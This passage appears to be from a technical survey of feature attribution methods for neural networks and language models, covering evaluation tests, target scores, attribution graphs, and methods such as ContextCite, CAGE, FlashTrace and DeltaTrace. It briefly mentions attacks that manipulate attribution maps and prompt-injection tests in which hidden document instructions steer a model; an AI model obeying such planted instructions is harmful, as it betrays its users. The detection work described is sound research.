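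They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods before choosing which pixels to remove. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another way of spreading out the high scores improved it in 74. A later version of the test, ROAD, showed the same pattern. The blur is computed from the map alone, so it can't add any information about the network.

This doesn't prove that blurring made the maps worse. Averaging noisy measurements adds no information either, yet the average can be a better estimate than any single measurement. The random rectangles are stronger evidence against the test because they contain no information about the network. The rectangles also cast some doubt on the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tend to remove whole objects.

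### Planting a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a task in which they know what the network must use. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) does this by reassigning the labels in an existing dataset so that the original content no longer predicts them well, then adding a feature that does, such as a watermark.

Suppose a two-class dataset of X-rays has random labels, and a watermark appears on exactly those images with the first label. A network that classifies 95% of new images correctly must be using the watermark, since the rest of the image would give it only 50% accuracy. A good attribution should then give a large share of its scores to the watermark's pixels. The labels need to be random because a network trained on the original labels might classify the X-rays by their medical content and never use the watermark.

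The espresso task works similarly, and both the gradient and guided backpropagation did well on it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, makes the weaker assumption that the tester knows a feature matters more to one network than to another. The tester can then check whether the feature's score changes accordingly. Some of the methods Yang tested were more likely than others to give high scores to unimportant features. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic setting, which gives the tester more control but is less like the networks people use.

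Even with a planted feature, it is not always clear which pixels should score highly. In the example above, an image with the second label has no watermark, and its absence is the evidence for that label. The pixels where the watermark would have been are ordinary, and whether they should score highly depends on the baseline, because the absence is a difference only when the image is compared with one that has the watermark.

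The tester also knows where to look, while a doctor who suspects nothing has to notice that one of the many bright areas on the map is a watermark. Some spurious features would be even harder to notice. If all the X-rays from one hospital are slightly blurred, the blur covers the whole image, so no bright patch would reveal it. Good results on planted watermarks therefore don't show that attributions help people find problems they haven't thought of.

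These tests usually assume that nobody is trying to deceive the user, but Sarpong and Commey cite several studies in which attackers changed an attribution map in almost any way they chose while barely changing the prediction.

### Agreement between methods

Attribution methods often give different results, which is a problem for a user who has no known answer to check against and wants to trust the features that several methods identify. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

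The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can learn from a single method. It does not imply that such disagreement is mathematically unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey draw that conclusion from it. Complete and linear methods with the same baseline agree exactly about additive models. Methods disagree because they measure different quantities and because of errors in computing the scores. For example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values disagree about the gloves although both are correct.

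Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that their attributions are correct, because methods can be wrong in the same way. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation have very different formulas. Yet when Hooker and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels that each method ranked highest and retrained the networks, the resulting accuracies differed by only about 4 to 5 percentage points, and all three methods did worse than a random ranking of pixels.

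### Preferences for certain words and positions

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested six attribution methods on text with no pattern to learn. One dataset consists of random sequences of 20 full stops and commas with random labels. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, ten times each on such data and recorded which token got the highest score in every test sequence. They argue that without bias, each of the 20 positions should get the highest score equally often.

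The plain gradient was furthest from an even spread in most cases. On the full stops and commas, its distance was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 and 0.07 for LIME. With ModernBERT, the gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence, while Integrated Gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

Two common measures of faithfulness did not detect this. One measures how much the prediction changes when the top token is removed, and the other how much it changes when only that token is kept. Both were close to 0 for nearly every method, because the models had learned so little that no change to the text affected their predictions much.

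Kamp and colleagues assume that a model trained on random labels doesn't rely on any position more than the others. That seems too strong. Random labels ensure that the model can't predict new labels, but its output may still vary slightly more with the first token than with the others, perhaps because of its earlier training. If so, a method that usually picks the first token describes the model correctly. The differences between methods are better evidence, since the methods were applied to the same models. A user who sees a high score on the first word of a sentence should at least try another method, or change the word and run the model again.

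The preferences were smaller on a realistic task. Kamp and colleagues trained the models to recognise statements about causes, then joined three sentences and tested them in all six possible orders. If the same sentence always received the highest attribution regardless of its position, each position would rank highest a third of the time. BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence. For ModernBERT, the distance from an even distribution across positions on causal texts was 0.11 with a version of SHAP and 0.01 with LIME.

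In the tests with random labels, the method whose preferred positions differed most from the others' was always the one furthest from an even spread. This is partly to be expected, because if most methods are close to an even spread, the one that differs most from them will usually also be furthest from an even spread.

### SHAP scores for internal components

Another way to test scores is to change the inside of a network and measure the effect. Samuel Xie and Noura Al-Moubayed did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They scored internal components of GPT-2 Small, an old language model. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, had split the activations of one layer into 32,768 components.

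Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these components. They computed each component's SHAP score for the probe's output and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences. Then they increased 116 of the components inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how much each increase changed the degree to which GPT-2 favored "wonderful" over "awful" as its prediction for the next word.

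The table gives the rank correlation of each kind of score with the size of these changes, ignoring sign, and with their direction.

| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Averaged SHAP, neural probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Averaged Integrated Gradients, neural probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |

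Only the correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 were statistically significant. SHAP was therefore weakly related to the size of the effects and not detectably related to their direction. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of input times gradient agreed with one another much better on the neural probe, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, so their agreement was a poor guide to whether they were right about GPT-2.

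The result for direction has a simple explanation, however. The linear probe gives component j a weight wj, and SHAP multiplies this weight by the activation's difference from the baseline average. Over the 2,000 sentences, the average score is therefore

wj · (average on 2,000 sentences − average on 100 baseline sentences)

Both groups of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the two averages estimate the same number. If the weight is 2 and the averages are 0.51 and 0.50, the score is +0.02. With another 100 baseline sentences, the second average might be 0.52 and the score −0.02. The sign of an averaged score therefore depends mostly on which sentences were sampled, even though the weight has a clear sign. SHAP scores for the neural probe have the same problem, because swapping an input and its baseline reverses the sign of every score.

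Scores for individual sentences avoid this averaging, but their correlation with the direction of the effect was still low. Among the components active in a sentence, it was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one. This may be partly because SHAP explained the probe, while the effects came from GPT-2, which doesn't necessarily use the components in the same way.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test with a known edit. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, a component that had changed outranked one that had not about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only opinion word from a sentence, the figure fell to 52%, barely better than chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many components. Another reason may be that most components are inactive in most sentences, so a component that the deletion switches off ends up close to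 its average and gets a small score.

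## Why attribution in language models usually explains one token

Xie and Al-Moubayed measured effects on one choice in GPT-2, whether the next word would be "wonderful" or "awful". Most attributions for language models explain a choice like this, although users usually want to know why a model wrote a whole answer.

### Each step is a classification

A language model reads a context made up of the prompt and any text it has already generated. One forward pass turns the context into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

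Each pass is therefore a classification with tokens as the classes. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens. The most likely next token is "No", with a log-probability of about −1.02 (a probability of 36%). A user can take that log-probability as the target score and compute Shapley values for the eight tokens, as they would for a table with eight columns.

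Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that any attribution method for classifiers can be used to explain one generated token. The method gives each earlier token a score for its direct effect on that token.

Even methods designed for generated text often explain a single token. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) starts with random scores and repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the context with words that another language model suggests. If the target token's probability falls, the replaced tokens' scores go up. The procedure stops once the target stays among the model's top three predictions when the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens are replaced.

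Explaining a text classifier's output takes one attribution per input, but explaining generated text takes one for every generated token. A six-token answer to the eight-token Krusty Krab prompt has 8 × 6 = 48 scores for the prompt tokens, plus 15 more if earlier answer tokens are scored too.

### Choosing the target score

Even for a single token, the user has to choose which number to explain. If zy is the logit of token y, the main options are

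logit: zy

log-probability: log py = zy − log Σv exp(zv)

probability: py

contrast with another token w: zy − zw = log py − log pw

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The first three always rise together if the other logits stay fixed, but changing a word in the prompt usually changes many logits at once. Their gradients are related by

∇ log py = ∇zy − Σv pv·∇zv

∇py = py · ∇ log py

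When the output being explained is the log-probability of a token y, a word gets credit only for raising y's logit by more than the probability-weighted average increase over all tokens. Explaining the probability instead multiplies every feature's gradient by the same number, y's probability p_y, so plain gradients rank the features in the same order. Integrated Gradients can rank them differently, because p_y varies along the path from the baseline to the input.

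For example, suppose the model's output depends only on word A in the first half of the path and only on word B in the second. The probability of the target rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the first half and from 0.01 to 0.5 in the second. Attributing the log-probability gives A a higher score than B, with log(100) ≈ 4.6 for A and log(50) ≈ 3.9 for B. Attributing the probability reverses the order, with about 0.01 for A and 0.49 for B.

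Nguyen measured such differences with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. The table compares how the prompt's tokens ranked when only the target score changed.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Shared tokens in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

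Part of the disagreement may come from numerical error. Integrated Gradients had large errors on this mixture-of-experts model, and Nguyen doesn't report how much a ranking changes when only the number of steps changes. But the rankings can differ even with exact computation, as the formulas show, so two attributions of the same token are comparable only if they explain the same score.

Contrastive attribution explains why a model preferred one token to another. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attributions often give the highest score to the last word, "from", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but that doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking".

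A made-up example shows how the contrast removes this shared evidence. Suppose "from" adds 4 to the logits of all three verbs. "Dog" adds 2 to "barking" and "walking" but nothing to "crying". "Stop" adds 1 to "barking" and "crying" and subtracts 1 from "walking".

| Word in the prompt | Logit of "barking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| from | 4 | 0 | 0 |
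| dog | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| stop | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All three columns are correct, and each alternative reveals a different reason for the choice.

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", where a good attribution should highlight "Katherine". Across five grammatical phenomena, contrastive scores for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo generally matched the expected words better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the important word was further from the predicted word.

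This test assumes that the models used the words that English grammar makes relevant, so it measures how well the explanations match a linguist's analysis more directly than how well they match what the model did. In a separate study, contrastive explanations also helped people predict which of two words GPT-2 would choose.

Some companies don't make log-probabilities available. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* names GPT-5 and Claude as models that provide none, and notes that others provide them only for the most likely tokens. Users of such models can still remove words and see whether the top token changes, but they miss every effect too small to change it.

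### Graphs of internal components

Attribution graphs, a newer tool from mechanistic interpretability, also start from the next token, but they follow the computation through the network's internal components. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), trains a substitute for some of a language model's layers, built from components that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, it draws a graph that links the prompt's tokens, the active components and the output logits by their direct effects on one another.

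Researchers build an attribution graph backward from the logits and keep the parts that most influence the output at one token position. In one example, where the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the target token is "DAG", the main paths to the target start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program on PyPI for making such graphs, also computes direct effects on output logits.

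For a longer answer, this procedure would produce a separate graph for each token, with the earlier answer tokens as part of the context. Each graph therefore adds detail about how the model predicted one token, but the graphs do not by themselves explain the whole answer.

Attribution graphs can also leave out the important part of a single prediction, because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed. When a model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph led back to option B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

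### From one token to a text

One obstacle to explaining more than one token is the step that picks a token from the probabilities. Suppose "noir" has a probability of 0.6 and "gris" has 0.4. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "noir" if the number is below 0.6. If it draws 0.3, lowering the probability of "noir" to 0.59 doesn't change the choice, so the gradient is zero. If the probability falls below 0.3, the choice jumps to "gris", and the gradient is undefined at the jump. Gradients therefore carry no information from a later token back through the choice of an earlier one.

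*Drifting Objectives for Refining Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) deals with the same break in training by using soft tokens, which blend the possible tokens instead of picking one, so that gradients can pass through. For attribution, this would mean explaining a model that reads a mixture of "noir" and "gris", which it never does in normal use.

Removal methods don't need gradients, so they can delete a word from the prompt and have the model write a new answer. But attribution divides a single number among the words in the prompt, so these methods must first reduce the difference between the two answers to a number.

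*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) scores each new answer by comparing it with the answer to the full prompt. A second model turns both texts into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. In the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to suggest a disease from a patient's symptoms, and the symptoms were the features.

This score measures how well a set of symptoms preserves the original answer. A misleading symptom that caused a wrong diagnosis would score highly, which is right if the user wants to know what produced the answer. The score also depends on the second model. "The patient has malaria" and "The patient does not have malaria" share most of their words, and if the model gives them similar vectors, replacing one with the other will hardly change the score.

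Another option is to hold the original answer fixed and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Pramanik and colleagues do this for spans of text, and *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does it for whole responses. The sum is a single number that gradient methods can explain, but it measures only how likely one exact wording is. A change to the prompt could lower it just by making the model more likely to give the same answer in other words.

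### When the same prompt gives different texts

Generating new answers can also give a different result each time, even with the same prompt. The next-token probabilities avoid this problem because the model computes them before a token is randomly chosen.

Naudot and colleagues examined what this randomness does to Shapley values. Suppose the patient has a fever and a cough, and the similarity scores are 0.2 with neither symptom in the prompt, 0.6 with fever alone, 0.5 with cough alone and 1 with both. The Shapley values are

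fever: ½ · (0.6 − 0.2) + ½ · (1 − 0.5) = 0.45

cough: ½ · (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ · (1 − 0.6) = 0.35

They add up to 0.8, the difference between both symptoms and neither, because the 0.6 for fever alone and the 0.5 for cough alone are each added once and subtracted once.

If the program generates a new answer from the model each time it uses a score, completeness is no longer guaranteed. For example, if the second answer for fever alone happens to score 0.7, the cough's value falls to 0.3 and the total to 0.75. Averaging several answers for each combination makes the values more stable but doesn't guarantee completeness, because two averages of random answers can also differ.

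The fix is to store one model output for each combination of features and reuse it. Naudot and colleagues prove that this restores completeness and satisfies symmetry and the dummy axiom. It also saves time: with 10 features, it reduces the number of model calls from 10,240 to 1,024.

| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new answer each time | no | yes | yes |
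| Shapley values, stored answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley values within a sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Occlusion | no | yes | yes |

The sliding window goes through the features in order and computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring ones at a time, keeping all the others present. With 10 features and a window of three, this takes about 64 model calls.

The entries for symmetry and the dummy axiom apply only when the measured scores are equal. A symptom that the model ignores can still receive a non-zero value, because the program compares an answer generated with the symptom to one generated without it, and the two may differ by chance. Storing answers does not prevent this, because each combination of symptoms has its own stored answer, so any chance difference between them is stored too.

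Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model seem less random than it is. A user who wants to explain its typical behaviour should average many answers per combination and reuse the averages. The values then add up exactly, and chance differences shrink with more answers.

### The cost of explaining every token

Even when the text is fixed, computing a separate attribution for every token takes a lot of computation. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate that explaining M generated tokens in a context of N tokens takes on the order of M × N computation. The attribution method has to run M times, and each run has to score all N tokens. They report that Integrated Gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token answer, or about 7 seconds per token.

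Much of this computation comes from keeping a separate list of scores for each generated token. If the user wants only one list for the whole answer, a program can add up the tokens' log-probabilities and compute the gradient of the sum in a single backward pass. Removal methods can also share work, because one forward pass over a fixed text gives the probabilities of all its tokens. The amount of computation is therefore a good reason to avoid explaining every token separately, but it is a weaker reason to avoid explaining the answer as a whole.

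### Outputs that become inputs

The hardest problem is that each token the model outputs becomes an input at every later step. Nguyen gives the example of a model that receives the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and answers "Le chien est noir."

When the model predicts "noir", it reads both the prompt and the prefix "Le chien est". If the user scores all these tokens, the attribution concentrates on the prefix, which helps to predict what kind of word comes next. If the user holds the prefix fixed and scores only the prompt, the attribution concentrates on "black". The user can also explain the whole French sentence, again scoring only the prompt.

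The model, the texts and the attribution method are the same in all three cases, but the questions differ. Nguyen therefore wants researchers to include what he calls an attribution contract with every attribution, stating the target score, what they hold fixed, which output they explain, how the model generates text, and which features can receive scores.

The model still receives the prefix as input when the prefix is held fixed. For Integrated Gradients, the baseline also contains the real prefix, so these tokens score exactly 0 because they are the same in the input and the baseline.

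Nguyen measured how much this matters on the same 120 questions. He first let every token receive a score, explained the logit of each answer token, and added up the absolute scores for each part of the context.

| Part of the context | Share of the attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat template | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

Much of the attribution to the chat template, the markers that separate the parts of a conversation, went to the token that marks the start of the text. This token carries no content but tends to attract attention in transformers. Excluding the template, the prefix has 45% of the attribution and the question 39%. These shares come from short answers, and the first token of an answer has no prefix, so they may be quite different for long answers.

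Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and ranked the prompt's tokens again. The rank correlation with the first ranking was 0.63, and the two top-five lists had 56% of their tokens in common. Deleting the prefix's scores from the first attribution is therefore not the same as holding the prefix fixed. As with the comparison of target scores, numerical error may account for some of the change.

The translation also shows why the prompt can have a small score at one step and still have a large influence on the answer. If the prompt said "cow" instead of "dog", the correct translation would be "La vache est noire", with the feminine form of the adjective. So "dog" helps determine whether the last word is "noir" or "noire". But by the time the model predicts that word, it can get the gender from "Le chien", so "dog" may score close to zero.

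Holding the prefix fixed doesn't solve this. If the user replaces "dog" with "cow" but keeps "Le chien est", the model may well still write "noir". "Dog" influenced the output through words the model had already written, and a single-step attribution either assigns that influence to those words or leaves it out.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that the prompt did not matter because the prefix scored high. In his example, a model invents a fact while summarising a document. Most of the attribution for the invented token goes to the preceding words of the summary, so a developer might decide that the document played no part and try to change how the model generates text. Nguyen advises holding the preceding words fixed and scoring only the document, which may reveal a passage that misled the model.

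When a language model invents a fact in a summary, a developer can run attribution on the invented token to find input passages that directly affected it. But a passage can score close to zero even if it led the model to write the preceding words and those words led to the invention. The developer can check for this by deleting the passage, generating several new summaries, and counting how often the invented fact comes back.

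## Attributing longer outputs to the prompt

The usual way to explain a longer output is to keep the response fixed and explain its total log-probability. For a prompt x and a response y1, …, yL, the target score is

F(x) = Σt log p(yt | x, y1, …, yt−1)

Each term is the log-probability of one response token, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. To test a change to the prompt, a program gives the model the changed prompt followed by the original response.

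Attributing the whole response to the prompt recovers some of the influence that attributing a single token misses. In the French translation, "dog" had little direct effect on "noir". The made-up numbers below show what might happen to the whole sentence if a mask replaced "dog" in the prompt.

| Token | Log-probability with "dog" | Log-probability with the mask | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le | −0.10 | −0.70 | 0.60 |
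| chien | −0.10 | −4.00 | 3.90 |
| est | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| noir | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Total | −0.35 | −4.90 | 4.55 |

"Dog" mainly affects "chien", and the total includes that effect. If the user explains only the last word, it drops out again.

The total still covers only one exact wording. If a change to the prompt lowers the total, the model may now be more likely to give the opposite answer, or the same answer in other words.

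*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) removes a word by averaging the response's probability over all the tokens that could take its place, rather than by masking it. Each token is weighted by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. The word's score is the log of the ratio of the response's probability with the word to this average. As with conditional removal in tables, a word that the rest of the prompt makes predictable scores close to zero, even if the model relies on it.

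### Removing sentences from the prompt

Prompts can contain whole documents, so scoring sentences is often more practical than scoring tokens. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME to do this. The method deletes random sets of sentences, measures the probability p of the original response each time, and fits LIME's linear model to log(p/(1 − p)).

The lasso sets most of the coefficients to zero, so the method needs few runs. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences because only two of the sentences mattered much. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 coefficients from 32 runs.

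Random deletions can also reveal repeated information. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the logit of the response is 4 if at least one of them is present and −4 if neither is. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. An unweighted linear fit without the lasso penalty gives each sentence a score of 4, and the scores add up to the full change of 8. *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) searches for combinations of prompt parts that jointly affect the response.

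Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two language models and three datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or beat occlusion, attention weights, gradients and text similarity at finding sentences whose removal made the response less likely. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in a document for the model to follow, ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

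A high score means that a sentence led to the response, but the sentence may not support what the response says. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, ContextCite can identify the misread sentence, while a search for supporting evidence may find nothing.

ContextCite can also explain a single statement within a response by using the statement's probability given the earlier text of the response. A sentence in the prompt that influenced the statement only through that earlier text then scores close to zero.

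### Comparing new responses

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) presents MExGen, which can explain models that return only text, without probabilities. MExGen alters parts of the prompt, has the model write a new response each time, and scores each new response by comparing it with the original response.

The comparison can use the cosine similarity of the two texts' vectors, as llmSHAP does, or BERTScore, which matches their tokens using BERT's vectors. A third option, a model trained to judge whether one text implies the other, should be better at distinguishing "The patient has malaria" from "The patient does not have malaria".

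MExGen limits the number of runs by scoring sentences first and then splitting only selected ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME also alters just a few parts at a time, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of parts.

Responses to a changed prompt include effects that spread from one generated word to the next. For example, replacing "dog" with "cow" in the prompt changes "noir" to "noire" in the response.

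Even so, Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities when they are available, because the resulting explanations did well in tests using several measures of change. BERTScore was the closest substitute. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more people judged the BERTScore explanations more faithful. But they judged by appearance, so the survey is better evidence of which explanations are convincing than of which are correct.

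### Tracing credit through generated tokens

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before a short answer, and users often want to explain only the answer. Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, does this by passing credit back through the generated text. It first applies an ordinary attribution method to every generated token, scoring both the prompt and the earlier generated tokens. It then replaces negative scores with zero and scales each generated token's scores to sum to 1.

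For example, suppose a prompt has two parts, p1 and p2, and the model generates y1 and then y2.

| Generated token | Credit to p1 | Credit to p2 | Credit to y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| y2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The direct scores for y2 favour p2, with 0.15 against 0.05. But y2 depends mostly on y1, which depends mostly on p1. CAGE multiplies the scores along each path and adds up the paths:

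p1: 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.77

p2: 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.23

The ranking is now reversed, and the two scores add up to 1. For longer texts, let A be the matrix of normalised scores. The total influence over all paths is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because a token can influence only later tokens.

CAGE assumes that no influence is negative. If one sentence scores 3 for a token and another scores −2, CAGE changes these to 1 and 0, so the second sentence seems to have had no effect. Walker and Ewetz found that results became much worse without this rule, and argue that negative scores would cancel and change sign unpredictably along the paths.

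CAGE also assumes that influence spreads linearly, in fixed proportions. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France in one sentence and for capital letters in another, and the model writes "PARIS". If the model then counts the letters in the word, only the first sentence matters to the count. CAGE would still credit both sentences for the count, in proportion to their influence on "PARIS".

Dividing by the sum also discards the overall size of the scores. Raw scores of 0.01 and 0.03 become 0.25 and 0.75, just as scores of 1 and 3 would. The method therefore attributes a token entirely to the context even when the model produced it almost entirely from memory.

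Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scores alone, using five attribution methods. CAGE did better in all 80 main deletion tests, which removed prompt sentences in order of their scores. They also added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and measured how evenly the attribution covered the relevant ones. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the gain depended on the underlying method. On Llama 3 8B, CAGE raised coverage from 0.26 to 0.44 with sentence removal but lowered it from 0.16 to 0.15 with Integrated Gradients.

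*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that estimates influence between parts of the reasoning without using the model's internals. AttriCoT fits a causal model to the log-probabilities of later parts, and the number of forward passes it needs grows linearly with the number of parts.

### Long reasoning and FlashTrace

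Pan and colleagues measured how much reasoning interferes with ordinary attribution. They had Qwen-3 8B find several items scattered through a long text, then used AttnLRP to explain its correct answers. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. With reasoning, the share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. This ranking excludes generated tokens, so smaller input scores alone can't explain the drop. The ordering of input tokens by attribution also became less accurate.

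The FlashTrace method makes more than one pass. The first pass explains the answer, and the next explains the reasoning tokens, weighted by the scores they got in the first. The input's final scores combine the results of these passes.

FlashTrace saves time by treating all the target tokens as a group. In an attention head, source token j contributes αij·vj to target token i, where αij is an attention weight and vj is a vector that does not depend on the target. The contribution to the whole group is

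Σi αij·vj = vj · Σi αij

so the program computes each vj only once, however many target tokens there are. For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times.

FlashTrace is faster than tracing every reasoning token separately, but it loses some accuracy. On a set of multi-step questions, it took 0.72 seconds instead of 11.2, and its result on a deletion test was about 10% worse.

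The main experiments use only one extra pass, which may not be enough for long reasoning. If each pass assigns 90% of the attribution to reasoning tokens, the input gets 10% from the first pass and 9% from the second, and the other 81% never reaches it. This affects the ranking of input tokens if the missing 81% belongs to different tokens than the 19% that reached the input.

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that reads images, where an officer's cap was important evidence for the answer but direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. Evidence can therefore reach an answer through many weak paths that a partial trace misses.

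### Signed scores with DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, compares the log-probability of a fixed response under the original prompt with its log-probability under a copy in which an end-of-text token replaces every token to be explained. The tokens' scores add up to the difference. A positive score means the token supported the response, and a negative score means it opposed it.

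Like DeepLIFT, DeltaTrace replaces slopes with ratios of changes between the two runs. When two quantities multiply, it splits their joint effect equally. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. The product rises by 1.6, from 0.2 to 1.8. DeltaTrace credits 0.8 to the change in the weight (0.4 times the average value of 2) and 0.8 to the change in the value (2 times the average weight of 0.4).

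The scores add up to the exact effect of masking all the tokens together, but masking one token alone may have a different effect from its score. Two networks that compute the same function can also get different scores, because the method uses the same ratio for a ReLU as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace and five other methods on 13 tasks, using Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 tasks. FlashTrace was better on the other three, which required the model to look up two, four or eight keys in a long text. In the table, a lower deletion score is better, and recovery is the share of relevant tokens that ranked in the top 10%.

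| Task | Deletion, FlashTrace | Deletion, DeltaTrace | Recovery, FlashTrace | Recovery, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| Four keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 40% | 47% |
| Eight keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |
| Maths problems | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |

On the key tasks, DeltaTrace found more of the relevant text but did worse on deletion, so which method looks better depends on the test. Both methods missed most of the relevant text when there were eight keys. On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace had the better deletion score on 9 of the 13 tasks but again scored worse on all three key tasks.

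The deletion test suits DeltaTrace because both mask tokens with the end-of-text token and measure the log-probability of the same fixed response. The recovery results are more independent evidence in DeltaTrace's favour. DeltaTrace and FlashTrace took about the same time over 16 examples, with medians adding up to 11.4 and 12.2 seconds respectively.

### Guarantees about credit

A company might want not only scores for one response but also a guarantee that its model credits every document that significantly affects what it writes. Cohen and Zhang (2026) study a precise version of this guarantee in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*. The model returns a text and a list of credited documents. If it sometimes leaves a document uncredited, the distribution of its texts in those cases must be close to the distribution it would produce without access to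 that document.

They prove that a model can satisfy this condition perfectly for every next token and still violate it for the whole text. Their counterexample has one document and texts of two letters. The first letter is "a" with probability p and "b" otherwise, whether or not the model has the document. The second letter works as follows:

| First letter | Second letter with the document | Second letter without it |
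|---|---|---|
| a | half the time "a" with credit, half the time "b" without credit | always "b" |
| b | always "a" with credit | always "a" |

Each step meets the condition. If the first letter is "a" and the model doesn't credit the document for the second, the second letter is always "b", as it would be without the document. If the first letter is "b", the model always credits the document, which the condition allows.

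Over the whole text, however, the only uncredited output is "ab". Without the document, the model writes "ab" with probability p and "ba" otherwise. If p is 0.01, "ab" makes up 100% of the uncredited texts but only 1% of the texts written without the document. Selecting the uncredited texts also selects those that begin with "a", although the document had no effect on the first letter.

Cohen and Zhang also consider adding credit to an existing model that can only be queried from outside. The new system must keep the model's distribution of texts exactly the same and not credit documents much more often than necessary. In the worst case, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the length of the output. The proof uses models in which a document matters only after one secret sequence of bits. A 20-bit sequence has about a million possibilities, and finding the right one can require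 trying a large share of them.

This result applies to the strictest form of the guarantee, which does not allow even a small probability of failure. In the same models, the document changes the distribution of texts by a vanishingly small amount, yet the guarantee still requires a fixed probability that the system credits it. Cohen and Zhang therefore question whether the definition is the right one.

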